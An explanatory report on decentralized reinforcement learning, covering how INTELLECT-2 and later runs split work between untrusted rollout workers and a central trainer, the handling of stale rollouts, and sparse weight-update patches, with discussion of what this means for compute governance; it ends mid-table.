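# Decentralized Reinforcement Learning on Untrusted Computers and Its Challenge to Compute Governance

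## Why large training runs could be overseen, and what reinforcement learning changes

Decentralized reinforcement learning is a method of training AI language models on computers that belong to many unrelated owners. In May 2025, Prime Intellect used it to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, with the help of contributors who connected their own machines over the internet. The method matters for compute governance, the practice of steering AI development by tracking or restricting chips, or by attaching legal duties to the computing itself. Most ideas in compute governance took shape when training a leading model meant running a very large data center full of chips together for months. Reinforcement learning now makes up a large part of training, and much of it does not need the chips to be in one place.

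### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and a worked example

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, used to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. In pretraining, the first phase of training, the model does this over huge amounts of existing text. For each batch of text, the chips make a forward pass, which produces the predictions. They then make a backward pass, which computes the gradient, the set of changes to the weights that should bring the predictions closer to the real text. Researchers measure this work in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and call the processing as a whole "compute".

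Reinforcement learning comes afterward. It starts from a base model, which can already write usable text, and trains it on its own attempts at tasks. Developers can reuse a base model many times. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry analysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all on GPT-4o. A base model may also have already undergone some reinforcement learning, as had QwQ-32B, the open model from which INTELLECT-2 started.

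In one example of reinforcement learning, the current version of the model, called the policy, makes 16 attempts at a math problem with a known answer. Each complete attempt, including its intermediate reasoning, is a rollout. A simple program checks the final answers and gives each rollout a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the version of the training algorithm that Fanucci and El Hassani describe in *Gumbel Substitution* (2026), a rollout's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 rollouts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right rollout scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update to the weights then makes the tokens in the right rollouts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable.

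If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues report in *INTELLECT-2* (2025) that Prime Intellect's team therefore kept generating rollouts until it had a full batch with nonzero scores. Each round of the run used 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 problems. Fanucci and El Hassani put the share of chips that generate rollouts in recent large runs at 80 to 84%.

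### Why pretraining favors one site

Pretraining is inefficient across distant computers because every copy of the model has to hold the same weights, and the weights change after every batch. In the usual arrangement, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from its share of the batch. The groups then exchange and average their gradients and update the weights. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which the computation for a batch takes 4 seconds. If the exchange takes 1 more second, the chips are idle for a fifth of the time. If it runs over the public internet and takes 60 seconds, they compute for 4 of every 64 seconds, or about 6% of the time.

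Training a large model over household internet connections would be impractically slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, at an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each of some 235,000 updates would take about eight days to transmit, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

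A rich enough company can lay its own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible pretraining run across 23 American sites, connected by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber, and estimates that the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. Groups that can't afford this can synchronize their sites less often. DiLoCo, a training method from Google DeepMind, lets each site work alone for up to 500 batches between synchronizations, which raises the useful time in the internet example from 6% to 97%. This reduces the model's quality, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, and that a run across 10,000 sites might need six times the FLOP to reach the same result.

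Rollouts mostly avoid the problem, because a machine writing one attempt needs nothing from a machine writing another. Kryś and colleagues say that reinforcement learning can involve 1,000 forward passes for each backward pass, compared with one in pretraining, since the model writes a rollout one token at a time and the weights change only after the scoring. Measured in FLOP, the imbalance is much smaller, about 4.5 to 1 in INTELLECT-2. Because the weights change less often, the machines need to synchronize less often. A rollout worker, a machine that only runs the model to generate rollouts, also sends back text and scores instead of gradients.

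Slow links can carry the rollouts that workers send to the trainer, the machines that turn scored rollouts into the next policy. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports typical speeds of 1 to 10 gigabits per second between separate clouds and 100 to 800 inside a specialized cluster. Sending updated weights from the trainer to every worker involves more data. Developers reduce the time workers spend waiting by using asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which workers continue with a policy a few updates old while the new one arrives.

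### Why compute looked governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute governance. It argues that compute matters because models have gained abilities fairly reliably as developers used more of it. The amount used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. The paper also argues that four properties of compute let governments control it in a way they cannot control the other ingredients of AI.

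The hardware for large training runs is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and such facilities can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and need permits. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could hide one underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding a building does not reveal which models run in it.

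Compute is excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip running one job is unavailable for another. A published algorithm has neither property. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, which nobody can do for the talent of a research team.

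Finally, the supply of AI chips depends on a few firms. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-center graphics chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced.

They rated the ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on each property:

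| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Three instruments depend on these properties. Site monitoring means watching data centers for signs of large training runs, for instance with a power meter. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that synchronized training could be detected from power readings in simulated data. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require cloud providers to identify who rents their computers, and providers can enforce these rules by refusing customers. Compute thresholds trigger duties such as reporting when a model's training exceeds a set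 amount of compute, usually 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

Sastry and colleagues also wrote that governing compute works best when a given capability takes a lot of compute, each unit of compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data center. Decentralized reinforcement learning bears mainly on the last condition. They warned that training spread over many sites or lower-quality chips might be harder to detect, but in February 2024 they called massively decentralized training "currently technically infeasible". Fifteen months later, INTELLECT-2 showed that it was feasible, at least for the phase that follows pretraining and for a model well below the largest in size.

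Later writers disagree about how much of the argument survives. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey of controls that could be built into chips, calls it "increasingly fragile" to assume that leading models train in identifiable data centers. It also reports a more radical objection from a critic named Mueller, that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control of the world's networked computers. This goes too far as an account of 2024, because Sastry and colleagues estimated that data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, so a regulator could target them and leave laptops and game consoles alone. The objection is stronger if ordinary hardware can do a useful part of the work, and Jaghouar and colleagues say that rollout workers can run on consumer-grade graphics chips. Some developers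 want this outcome. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) repeats the four properties and presents decentralized training as a direct attack on the bottleneck that makes governance possible.

### Distributed, decentralized and hybrid runs

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for two kinds of training, which Kryś and colleagues propose to separate. In their terms, distributed training uses several distant pools of compute with a central entity in charge, while decentralized training uses compute that a community provides, with no central coordinator. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is one of their examples of distributed training. A more recent example is Cursor's coding model, Composer 2. According to Ruan and colleagues, Cursor trained it with reinforcement learning across three regions of graphics chips because no single region could hold the whole job. Epoch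 AI's plan for 23 linked sites is also distributed training by this definition, although its title says "decentralized".

For a regulator, the two have little in common. A company that trains across a dozen of its own sites is still one company, with an address, a record of chip purchases and probably a large bill for fiber. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz called the fears for oversight overstated, because only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply the compute for a leading model, even across several locations. The article adds that reinforcement learning could weaken this reassurance, because it might remove the need for big facilities and big cables.

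Almost nothing meets the strict definition of decentralized training. Kryś and colleagues write that no protocol is yet fully decentralized, but their diagram gives INTELLECT-1, an earlier Prime Intellect model that contributors pretrained across several continents, as an example of decentralized training. INTELLECT-2 more clearly falls short of the definition. Prime Intellect ran a trusted central cluster that computed every weight update, trusted machines that checked the incoming rollouts, and a central program that handed out tasks. Only the rollout workers were permissionless, meaning that anyone whose machine met the technical requirements could join without prior approval. Reliquary, the network on which Fanucci and El Hassani trained their 9-billion-parameter model in 2026, divides the work similarly. There, 161 accounts supplied the rollouts, while the trainer and the coordinator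 remained trusted.

Both runs are therefore hybrids. Ownership is a better test of whether such projects are decentralized than the absence of a coordinator. A run counts as decentralized if many independent parties own the machines, even if it has a central trainer. Whether it has one still matters a good deal to a regulator looking for someone to hold responsible.

Whether decentralized reinforcement learning threatens compute governance depends on whether scattered, slow and possibly dishonest machines can produce a capable model, and at what scale, and on whether such a run would escape oversight. INTELLECT-2 improved only modestly on its base model. In December 2025, Epoch AI judged that training over the internet was probably feasible at the scale of the leading models, but that decentralized developers were unlikely to gather enough compute to reach that scale this decade. A successful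 run would not necessarily escape oversight, since the trainer may sit in a data center that an inspector can visit, and somebody had to pretrain the base model first. But a run that falls far short of the leading models could still lie outside the rules if no single contributor does enough computing to attract notice.

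## How the work divides between rollout workers and a central trainer

In INTELLECT-2, contributors' machines did roughly four-fifths of the computation and Prime Intellect's cluster did the rest. Whether a larger project could split the work the same way depends mostly on how old a rollout can get before it harms training, and on how much hardware a contributor needs to produce rollouts.

### One training step of INTELLECT-2

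Each rollout worker started by checking a small web service, run by Prime Intellect, that returned the number of the earliest training step still short of rollouts, and it kept checking regularly. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, this let machines join or leave without interrupting the run.

The worker then drew problems from a pool of 285,000, of which 259,000 were in mathematics and the rest in programming. To keep contributors from picking easy problems or repeating old ones, the software computed a seed, the number that fixes a random draw, from the worker's address, the step number and how many files the worker had already sent for that step. Prime Intellect could repeat the draw to check whether the worker had used the right problems.

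The worker ran the model on those problems and scored the results itself. For programming problems, it ran the generated code against tests. A solution that passed only some of them earned nothing, because a model could get partial credit by memorizing the public tests. To let users set how long the model thinks, the team also gave each problem a target length and reduced the reward by 0.0003 for every token the rollout was over or under it. A correct answer that ran 1,000 tokens over its target scored 0.7.

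Finally, the worker uploaded its rollouts with evidence that it had run the right model. Trusted machines checked this evidence with a method called TOPLOC, usually within a minute. Once 4,096 usable rollouts had come in, the trainer took about 22 minutes to work through them in eight batches of 512, updating the weights after each batch. It then sent the new weights to the workers through SHARDCAST, Prime Intellect's system for distributing large files.

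### The objective and its extra limit

The trainer used GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its central formula is:

J(θ) = E [ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Âᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âᵢ ) ]

- J(θ) is the quantity that the trainer tries to increase by changing θ, the model's weights.
- E is the average over problems.
- G is the number of rollouts per problem, here 16, and i runs over them.
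- oᵢ is the i-th rollout, |oᵢ| is its length in tokens, and t runs over those tokens.
- Âᵢ is the rollout's advantage, which is the score from the earlier example: +1.73 for a right rollout and −0.58 for a wrong one.
- ρᵢₜ is the probability that the current weights give to token t, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it.
- ε is 0.2, so the clip function turns any ratio below 0.8 into 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 into 1.2.

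INTELLECT-2 averaged its training loss over all tokens instead of rollout by rollout, which gave longer rollouts more weight. It also added two small terms to the loss, one of which discouraged the model from drifting far from a reference version.

The clip is meant to keep any one update from going too far. If a token belongs to a correct rollout, raising its probability increases the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2. After that, the "min" selects the clipped product, which stays constant, so raising the probability further doesn't increase the objective.

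For a wrong rollout, the "min" has the opposite effect. If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.1% and the current weights give it 10%, the ratio is 100. The unclipped product is −58 and the clipped one is about −0.7, so the "min" is −58. The designers of these objectives intended this, since a strong correction away from a bad rollout seems desirable. But the push on the weights is proportional to the ratio, so a few such tokens can dominate an update. Jaghouar and colleagues saw sudden loss spikes that led to model collapse, especially as their models got larger, and they identified this lack of clipping as a major cause.

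To fix this, they added a second limit, δ, and set it to 4. The first product inside the "min" becomes min(ρᵢₜ, δ) Âᵢ, so the token in the example contributes −2.3 instead of −58. The limit has to be higher than 1 + ε, or the trainer could not make large corrections. Training became much more stable with this change.

In INTELLECT-2, the trainer calculated the "old policy" probabilities in the ratio with its own weights at the start of each step, rather than using those from the policy that generated the rollout, because the figures from the workers' software were numerically unreliable. The ratio therefore measured how far the model had moved within the current step, and the trainer treated a rollout from two steps earlier as if the newest policy had generated it. This works only while the two policies remain similar.

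### How old a rollout can be

In synchronous training, the same chips generate a full batch of rollouts, switch to training, and then switch back. Every rollout comes from the newest policy, but each update has to wait for the slowest rollout. In a small test with a 32-billion-parameter model, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found that generation took 49% of each step's time, and 58% when the model reasoned at length.

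One-step asynchronous training uses separate chips for training and generation. While the trainer computes an update, the workers generate the next batch with the previous step's weights. Jaghouar and colleagues cite the open models Tülu 3 and Llama 4 as examples. The method suits a data center, where new weights reach the workers almost at once.

INTELLECT-2 used two-step asynchrony because its weights took 14 minutes on average to reach the workers. In the experiment with shorter reasoning, collecting enough checked rollouts for a batch took roughly another 22 minutes. A full batch made with new weights thus arrived about 36 minutes after their release, while the trainer needed a new batch every 22 minutes. In the experiment with longer reasoning, the delay was about 43 minutes and the trainer's step took 21. In both cases, allowing a delay of about two steps kept the trainer busy.

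Accepting older rollouts also reduces the number of workers a project needs. *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a central trainer and rollout workers on ordinary internet connections, and gives a rule for how many workers it needs. The time between weight releases must be long enough to deliver the weights and generate all the rollouts that the trainer will use. With INTELLECT-2's figures, releasing weights every step would leave 8 minutes to generate 4,096 rollouts, or 512 a minute. Releasing them every second step would leave 30 minutes for 8,192 rollouts, or 273 a minute, so the same trainer would need just over half as many workers.

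Before the main run, Prime Intellect tested whether delay hurts learning. The team repeated an earlier synchronous experiment, DeepScaleR, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and rollouts limited to 2,048 tokens. With delays of up to four steps, rewards rose along the same path as in the synchronous version.

That test was far smaller than the real run, and training did become unstable at 32 billion parameters. The gradients grew steadily, and a larger share of tokens hit the clipping limits. After about 150 steps, the model's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, stopped falling and began to rise. Soon afterward the model collapsed in every test run. Limiting the size of each gradient delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

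It is unclear how much of this came from delay. Smaller models stayed stable on the same kind of task, which suggests that size was a factor. QwQ-32B also broke down sooner than another 32-billion-parameter model built on the same pretrained model. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect that QwQ-32B's earlier reinforcement learning caused this. If they are right, decentralized projects may have more difficulty when they start from the best open models, since most of those have also had reinforcement learning.

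Later experiments suggest that a safe number of steps does not exist on its own, because the limit depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and varied both the learning rate and the number of updates between weight synchronizations. They used plain GRPO without extra safeguards. Both models gave the same results:

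| Updates between synchronizations | Learning rate 10^-6 | 5 × 10^-7 | 2 × 10^-7 | 10^-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Collapse after 32 updates | Collapse after 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | Collapse after 32 | Collapse after 64 | Collapse after 160 | Stable |
| 32 | Collapse after 32 | Collapse after 64 | Collapse after 160 | Collapse after 320 |

Doubling the interval halved the highest stable learning rate. Stability therefore depended on the product of the interval and the learning rate, with the boundary between 1.6 × 10^-6 and 3.2 × 10^-6. Runs that later collapsed often improved at first, so early progress was not evidence that a run would remain stable. Lower learning rates allowed longer intervals, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way learned more slowly.

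INTELLECT-2 was on the wrong side of that boundary. Its trainer made eight updates per step, so a two-step delay meant that rollout workers used weights at least 16 updates old. Multiplying 16 by the learning rate of 3 × 10^-7 gives about 4.8 × 10^-6. The comparison is rough, because the model was different and Prime Intellect used safeguards that the Llama experiments deliberately left out. Still, delay plausibly contributed to the instability. Results given in "steps" can also mislead, since a step may contain one update or eight.

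Other tests found different limits. In the ECHO-2 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, Song and colleagues found that delays of up to six steps kept accuracy within about 5% of the synchronous version, while a delay of 11 steps could make training unstable. In *GEPO*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) simulated network delays of up to 30 minutes, during which the trainer could make as many as 64 updates. Ordinary GRPO raised their 8-billion-parameter model's average score on four sets of math problems from 54.1 to 61.8 without delay, but only to 56.6 with it. The two settings also differed in one penalty term, so delay may not explain the whole gap.

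They trace the problem to the probability ratio. As the two policies drift apart, some rollouts that were very unlikely under the old policy become likely under the new one, and dividing by a tiny probability gives an enormous ratio. Their method instead divides by an average over the whole group, so a single unlikely rollout can't bring the divisor close to zero. It reached 65.0 without delay and 62.6 with it. This shows that a better algorithm can prevent much of the performance loss from delay, at least in a simulation with four worker nodes.

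Some of the apparent harm from using out-of-date rollouts may come from problem difficulty rather than delay. In *DORA* (2026), rollouts that were one step out of date scored worse than fresh ones, but they were also 47% longer at the median. Hard problems take longer, so their rollouts are more likely to finish after an update. Among problems of equal difficulty, the gap in scores disappeared. This finding covers only delays of up to three steps and the quality of individual rollouts, so it doesn't rule out the slow build-up that the Llama experiments found.

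Researchers limit delay in several ways. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates delay during generation from delay while a finished rollout waits for the trainer. It reports that an 8-billion-parameter model learned faster when the trainer rejected rollouts beyond a certain age. *Stale but Stable* (2026) finds that a fixed clipping limit becomes less reliable as delay grows, and proposes one that adapts to a rollout's age. Scattered workers face a further delay that no clipping rule removes, because the weights are already old when they reach the workers.

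### Why the workers did most of the computing

The workers used 4.5 times as many FLOP as the trainer, averaged over two experiments, a ratio that Jaghouar and colleagues round to about 4 elsewhere. This is surprising at first, because training on a token takes more arithmetic than generating it.

For a model with N parameters, generating one token takes about 2N FLOP, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training on that token takes about 6N, with 2N for another forward pass and 4N for the backward pass. If the trainer used every rollout, the workers would do only a third as much arithmetic as the trainer. If the project keeps only a fraction f of the rollouts, the workers generate 1/f tokens for each token the trainer uses, and the ratio of worker to trainer arithmetic becomes (2N/f) / 6N, or 1/(3f). A ratio of 4 then means that f is about 8%, and a ratio of 4.5 means about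 7%. Recalculating the old probabilities adds another forward pass for the trainer, which would lower the estimate of f to about 6%.

Epoch AI attributes the high ratio to Prime Intellect's filter, which discarded every group of 16 rollouts with identical rewards. The filter probably explains only part of it. If the model solves a problem 75% of the time, all 16 attempts succeed in only 1% of groups. At a 95% solve rate this happens in 44% of groups, and at 99% in 85%. For the filter alone to discard 92% of the rollouts, QwQ-32B would have to almost always solve or almost always fail nearly every problem, although Prime Intellect had already removed the problems that a much weaker model usually solved. Some of the discarded rollouts probably arrived too late or came from outdated weights.

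Rollout workers account for an even larger share of the chip time than of the FLOP. To generate a token, a chip has to read all of the model's weights from memory, and a 32-billion-parameter model's weights take up about 62 GB. An Nvidia H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so it could read the weights 54 times a second and generate at most 54 tokens a second for a single rollout. That uses well under 1% of the chip's capacity for arithmetic. Workers get around this by generating many rollouts at once, so that each reading of the weights serves them all. But each rollout also needs its own stored context, which takes up memory and has to be read too. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory speed as the main limit on generation and puts a single round of rollouts for a 32-billion-parameter model at 15 to 20 minutes.

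Consumer graphics cards are therefore worth considering for rollouts. In May 2026 an RTX 5090 rented for $0.35 an hour, compared with $3.06 for an A100, an older data-center chip. Song and colleagues moved the rollouts to RTX 5090s and cut the cost of training an 8-billion-parameter model by about a third while reaching the same accuracy. When they trained QwQ-32B with 76 RTX 5090 workers, they saved only 4.6% compared with a setup in which ten H100s generated rollouts on a fast internal network.

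Large centralized runs in 2026 also devoted most of their chips to rollouts, though smaller ones varied a good deal. The biggest run trained Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters from the American company Reflection, and generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes Prime Intellect's next model, which the company trained in a single cluster. Other examples come from *FlashNext-RL* (2026), on software-engineering tasks; *Qwen-CUA* (2026), on teaching a model to operate a computer; and *Miles v0.1* (2026) and *Maco-RL* (2026), both on training agents.

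| Run | Chips for training | Chips for rollouts | Rollout chips per training chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 1,920 | 8,576 | 4.5 |
| *FlashNext-RL* | 8 | 24 | 3 |
| Senghaas and colleagues | 128 | 352 | 2.75 |
| *Qwen-CUA* | 256 | 256 | 1 |
| *Miles v0.1* | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| *Maco-RL* | 64 | 32 to 40 | 0.5 to 0.6 |

Part of the variation comes from the size of the cluster. *Miles v0.1* trained a 744-billion-parameter model on only 64 chips, and the trainer needed many of them just to hold the model. In a bigger cluster, the trainer has more chips than that minimum, and the rest can go wherever they speed up the run most. An even split can also leave the trainer waiting for rollouts. In *PEARL* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fix software, rollouts took 81.8% of the running time even with four times as many chips as training. Beam is the best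 guide to a run near the scale of the leading models, and its split almost exactly matches INTELLECT-2's. If such a run were decentralized in the same way, about four-fifths of its chips could in principle be away from the trainer's site.

### What a worker needs

In practice, few contributors could take part in a run with a trillion-parameter model, because each worker has to hold the whole model. This is manageable at 32 billion parameters. Jaghouar and colleagues said that a machine with four RTX 3090s, gaming cards with 24 GB of memory each, was enough to join INTELLECT-2. They planned to give weaker machines problems with shorter thinking budgets to help them keep up. At the same 16-bit precision, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes, which would fill more than 80 of these cards.

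Storing the weights in 8 bits halves the memory they need, and the system in *Miles v0.1* did this for its rollouts. Each group of four chips held a full copy of the 744-billion-parameter model, which took about 186 GB per chip, far more than the 32 GB on an RTX 5090. In an open project, the agreed setup must specify the lower precision, because TOPLOC flags an unannounced change of precision as tampering.

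The design of recent models makes the mismatch worse. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion weights for each token. Generating a token with Beam therefore takes less arithmetic than with QwQ-32B, but a worker needs nearly 16 times as much memory at the same precision.

Several contributors could share one copy of the model, with each machine holding some of its layers. Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect has done this in SYNTHETIC-2, a project that generated training data. This is slow because each new token has to pass through every machine in turn. With ten machines and a 50-millisecond delay between neighbors, a token would take half a second and a rollout of 10,000 tokens about 83 minutes. The group can keep its chips busy by working on many rollouts at once, but by the time each rollout finished, the version of the model that produced it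 would be several training steps out of date.

Agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many turns, raise the requirements again. INTELLECT-2's workers ran the generated programs on their own machines in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was good enough for short exercises. Jaghouar and colleagues warned that tasks involving file access would need stronger isolation. For INTELLECT-3, Senghaas and colleagues ran more than 4,000 sandboxes at once for programming exercises. For software repair, they prepared over 20,000 images with code projects already installed and let the model take up to 200 turns per task. Their first design took as long as 2.5 seconds to run a command when thousands of sandboxes were active, so they built their own system.

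Contributors might not need to run the sandboxes. In *Qwen-CUA*, up to 2,000 environments ran on cloud machines separate from the chips that generated the rollouts. A decentralized project could do the same and have contributors only generate text, but every turn would then require sending data over the internet. This setup would also put more of the run in one place, under one operator's control.

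Long rollouts also conflict with slow weight delivery. In *FlashNext-RL*, a rollout can reach 131,072 tokens, and the trainer may release several new policies before the rollout finishes. Centralized systems handle this by replacing the weights mid-rollout. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes servers that pull new weights directly from the trainer's memory, with no strict limit on how old a token may be. Senghaas and colleagues also updated weights mid-rollout for INTELLECT-3, but discarded any rollout generated by more than eight policies. Without the mid-rollout updates, each step took more than twice as long.

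Such updates are much harder over the internet. INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion parameters, or about 212 GB at 16 bits each. Sending them at the speed INTELLECT-2 achieved would take about 48 minutes, nearly as long as two of INTELLECT-3's 25-minute training steps, before a worker could use the new weights.

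## Sending new weights to scattered machines

Sending new weights to the workers is the one heavy transfer left in decentralized reinforcement learning. A batch of 4,096 rollouts, even at 10,000 tokens each, is only about 41 million tokens, or roughly 160 MB, and many contributors share the uploading. But every worker in INTELLECT-2 needed its own 62 GB copy of each new policy. The speed of the weight transfer affects which machines can take part in a run.

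### Relay servers and the cost of full copies

Prime Intellect's SHARDCAST sends new weights to workers much as content delivery networks deliver online video. The trainer splits the weights file into pieces, called shards, and uploads them to a set of relay servers. Workers download the shards from the relays, and can fetch the first ones while the trainer is still uploading the last. The relays keep only the five most recent versions of the weights, because the trainer usually rejects rollouts from older ones.

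Workers spread their downloads across relays, because they would slow down the fastest one if they all used it. Each worker first downloads a dummy file from every relay to estimate its speed and reliability. It then picks relays at random, giving better ones a higher chance, and keeps updating its estimates. Jaghouar and colleagues found that this works better than always choosing the best relay, even when nobody else is downloading, because several connections together carry more than any single one.

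After a worker reassembles the file, it computes a SHA-256 checksum, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compares it with the trainer's. If the two differ, the worker discards the file and tries the next version, since a second download would probably finish too late to be useful. The check protects the run, and it also protects contributors because Prime Intellect could penalize a worker for using the wrong weights.

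Prime Intellect decided against having workers pass shards to one another, as people do in file-sharing networks, because contributors would have seen each other's internet addresses and could have attacked each other's machines. The relays accepted connections only from workers active in the run, and the company could block any worker that misbehaved. Opening the run to strangers therefore made it more dependent on servers under one company's control.

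Delivering the 62 GB file in the average time of 14 minutes takes a speed of about 590 megabits per second (496 gigabits over 840 seconds). Many home connections are much slower. At 60 megabits per second, the download takes about 2.3 hours, or more than six of INTELLECT-2's 22-minute training steps, and the relays would have deleted the file before it finished. Someone with four suitable gaming cards and a connection that slow could therefore have met the hardware requirement without contributing a usable rollout.

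### Why most weights stay the same

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) show in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that almost all of this traffic is unnecessary. In reinforcement learning, an update leaves about 99% of the weights that workers use exactly the same, because most changes are too small to remain after rounding.

Workers usually store each weight in a 16-bit format, BF16, which can represent only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. The steps between values are larger for larger weights, growing from about 0.0078 between 1 and 2 to 0.0625 between 8 and 16. A change smaller than half a step, or roughly 1/256 of the weight, normally disappears when the computer rounds the result.

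The trainer avoids losing these small changes by keeping a more precise 32-bit copy, the master weights. It applies every update to the master weights and then rounds them to 16 bits for the next forward pass. Workers receive only the rounded version.

Updates in reinforcement learning are usually too small to change the stored weights after rounding. Adam, the standard method for turning gradients into updates, scales each gradient by its recent size, so a typical update is about as large as the learning rate whether the gradient is large or small. At a learning rate of 3 × 10^-6, a weight of 0.01 moves by about 0.000003 per update. Its rounding threshold is about 0.00004, so a weight that starts in the middle of its rounding interval would need around 13 updates in the same direction before its stored value changed.

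A single typical update reaches the threshold only if the weight is smaller than about 0.0008. Miahi and Belilovsky examined five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that only 2.4 to 5.2% of their weights were that small. When they trained each model for 400 steps, on average about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next, and the figure never fell below 98%. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, so nearly all of them were being updated, but most changes did not affect the rounded weights until enough had accumulated in the master weights.

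This depends on the low learning rates of reinforcement learning. In the same experiments, rates above about 5 × 10^-6 made training unstable, so the rates that keep training stable also leave most rounded weights unchanged. Pretraining uses rates at least 100 times as high and would benefit much less. Miahi and Belilovsky's analysis covers only Adam and its close relatives, and they warn that it may not carry over to other optimizers such as Muon.

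Other teams found similar figures in larger models. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured models from 8 to 671 billion parameters and found at least 98% of the weights unchanged at every size. In the largest model, the unchanged share soon exceeded 99.5%. Ruan and colleagues report somewhat higher rates of change for some models, including 1.85% for one with 72 billion parameters and 2.56% for one with 8 billion, so "about 1%" is a typical value that varies by model.

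The number format makes a bigger difference than the training algorithm. Hu and colleagues tried five kinds of reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model, and between 0.60 and 0.70% of the BF16 weights changed in all of them. But when they rounded the same updates to different formats, the shares were far apart:

| Format | Share of weights that changed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit (master weights) | 99.5% |
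| 16-bit, FP16 | 2.4% |
| 16-bit, BF16 | 0.61% |
| 8-bit, FP8 | 0.07% |

A worker that stores the model in 8 bits to save memory would therefore also have less to download.

### Turning the changes into a patch

The changes are spread throughout the model. Hu and colleagues found that only 5 to 6% of its tensors, the blocks in which a model stores its weights, had no changes at all at a given step. A system therefore can't just skip the parts that stayed the same, and has to list the changed weights one by one. PULSE, Miahi and Belilovsky's system, does this as follows:

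1. After an update, the trainer rounds the master weights to 16 bits and compares the result, bit by bit, with the previous rounded version.
2. It lists the position and new value of every weight that differs.
3. It replaces each position with the distance from the previous one on the list. If one weight in 100 has changed, these distances average about 100, so they take up much less space than positions that can run into the billions.
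4. It compresses the list with a general-purpose compression program and uploads it.
5. Each worker unpacks the list and writes the new values over the old ones.

The worker does no arithmetic on the weights, so its copy matches the trainer's rounded version exactly.

Much of a patch's size comes from recording the positions of the changed weights. A plain list needs 2 bytes for each new value and 4 for its position, while a full copy needs only 2 bytes per weight. If a fraction ρ of the weights changes, a plain patch is therefore smaller than the full copy by a factor of 2 / (6ρ), or 1 / (3ρ). When 1% of the weights change, that factor is about 33, whereas it would be 100 if positions took no space. Hu and colleagues reduce the size to about 3.2 bytes per changed weight by storing the distances between positions and compressing the values. At a change rate of 0.62%, the factor is then 2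 / (0.0062 × 3.2), or about 100.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, Miahi and Belilovsky put the reduction in data sent at about 100 times, from 14 GB to 140 MB. In their tests of different compression programs, the default program gave a factor of 79 at a learning rate of 3 × 10^-6. A live run at a third of that rate gave a factor of about 130. The table shows what a 100-fold reduction would mean for larger models, at INTELLECT-2's average speed and on a slow home connection.

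| Parameters | Full weights | Full copy at 590 Mb/s | Full copy at 60 Mb/s | One hundredth at 590 Mb/s | One hundredth at 60 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
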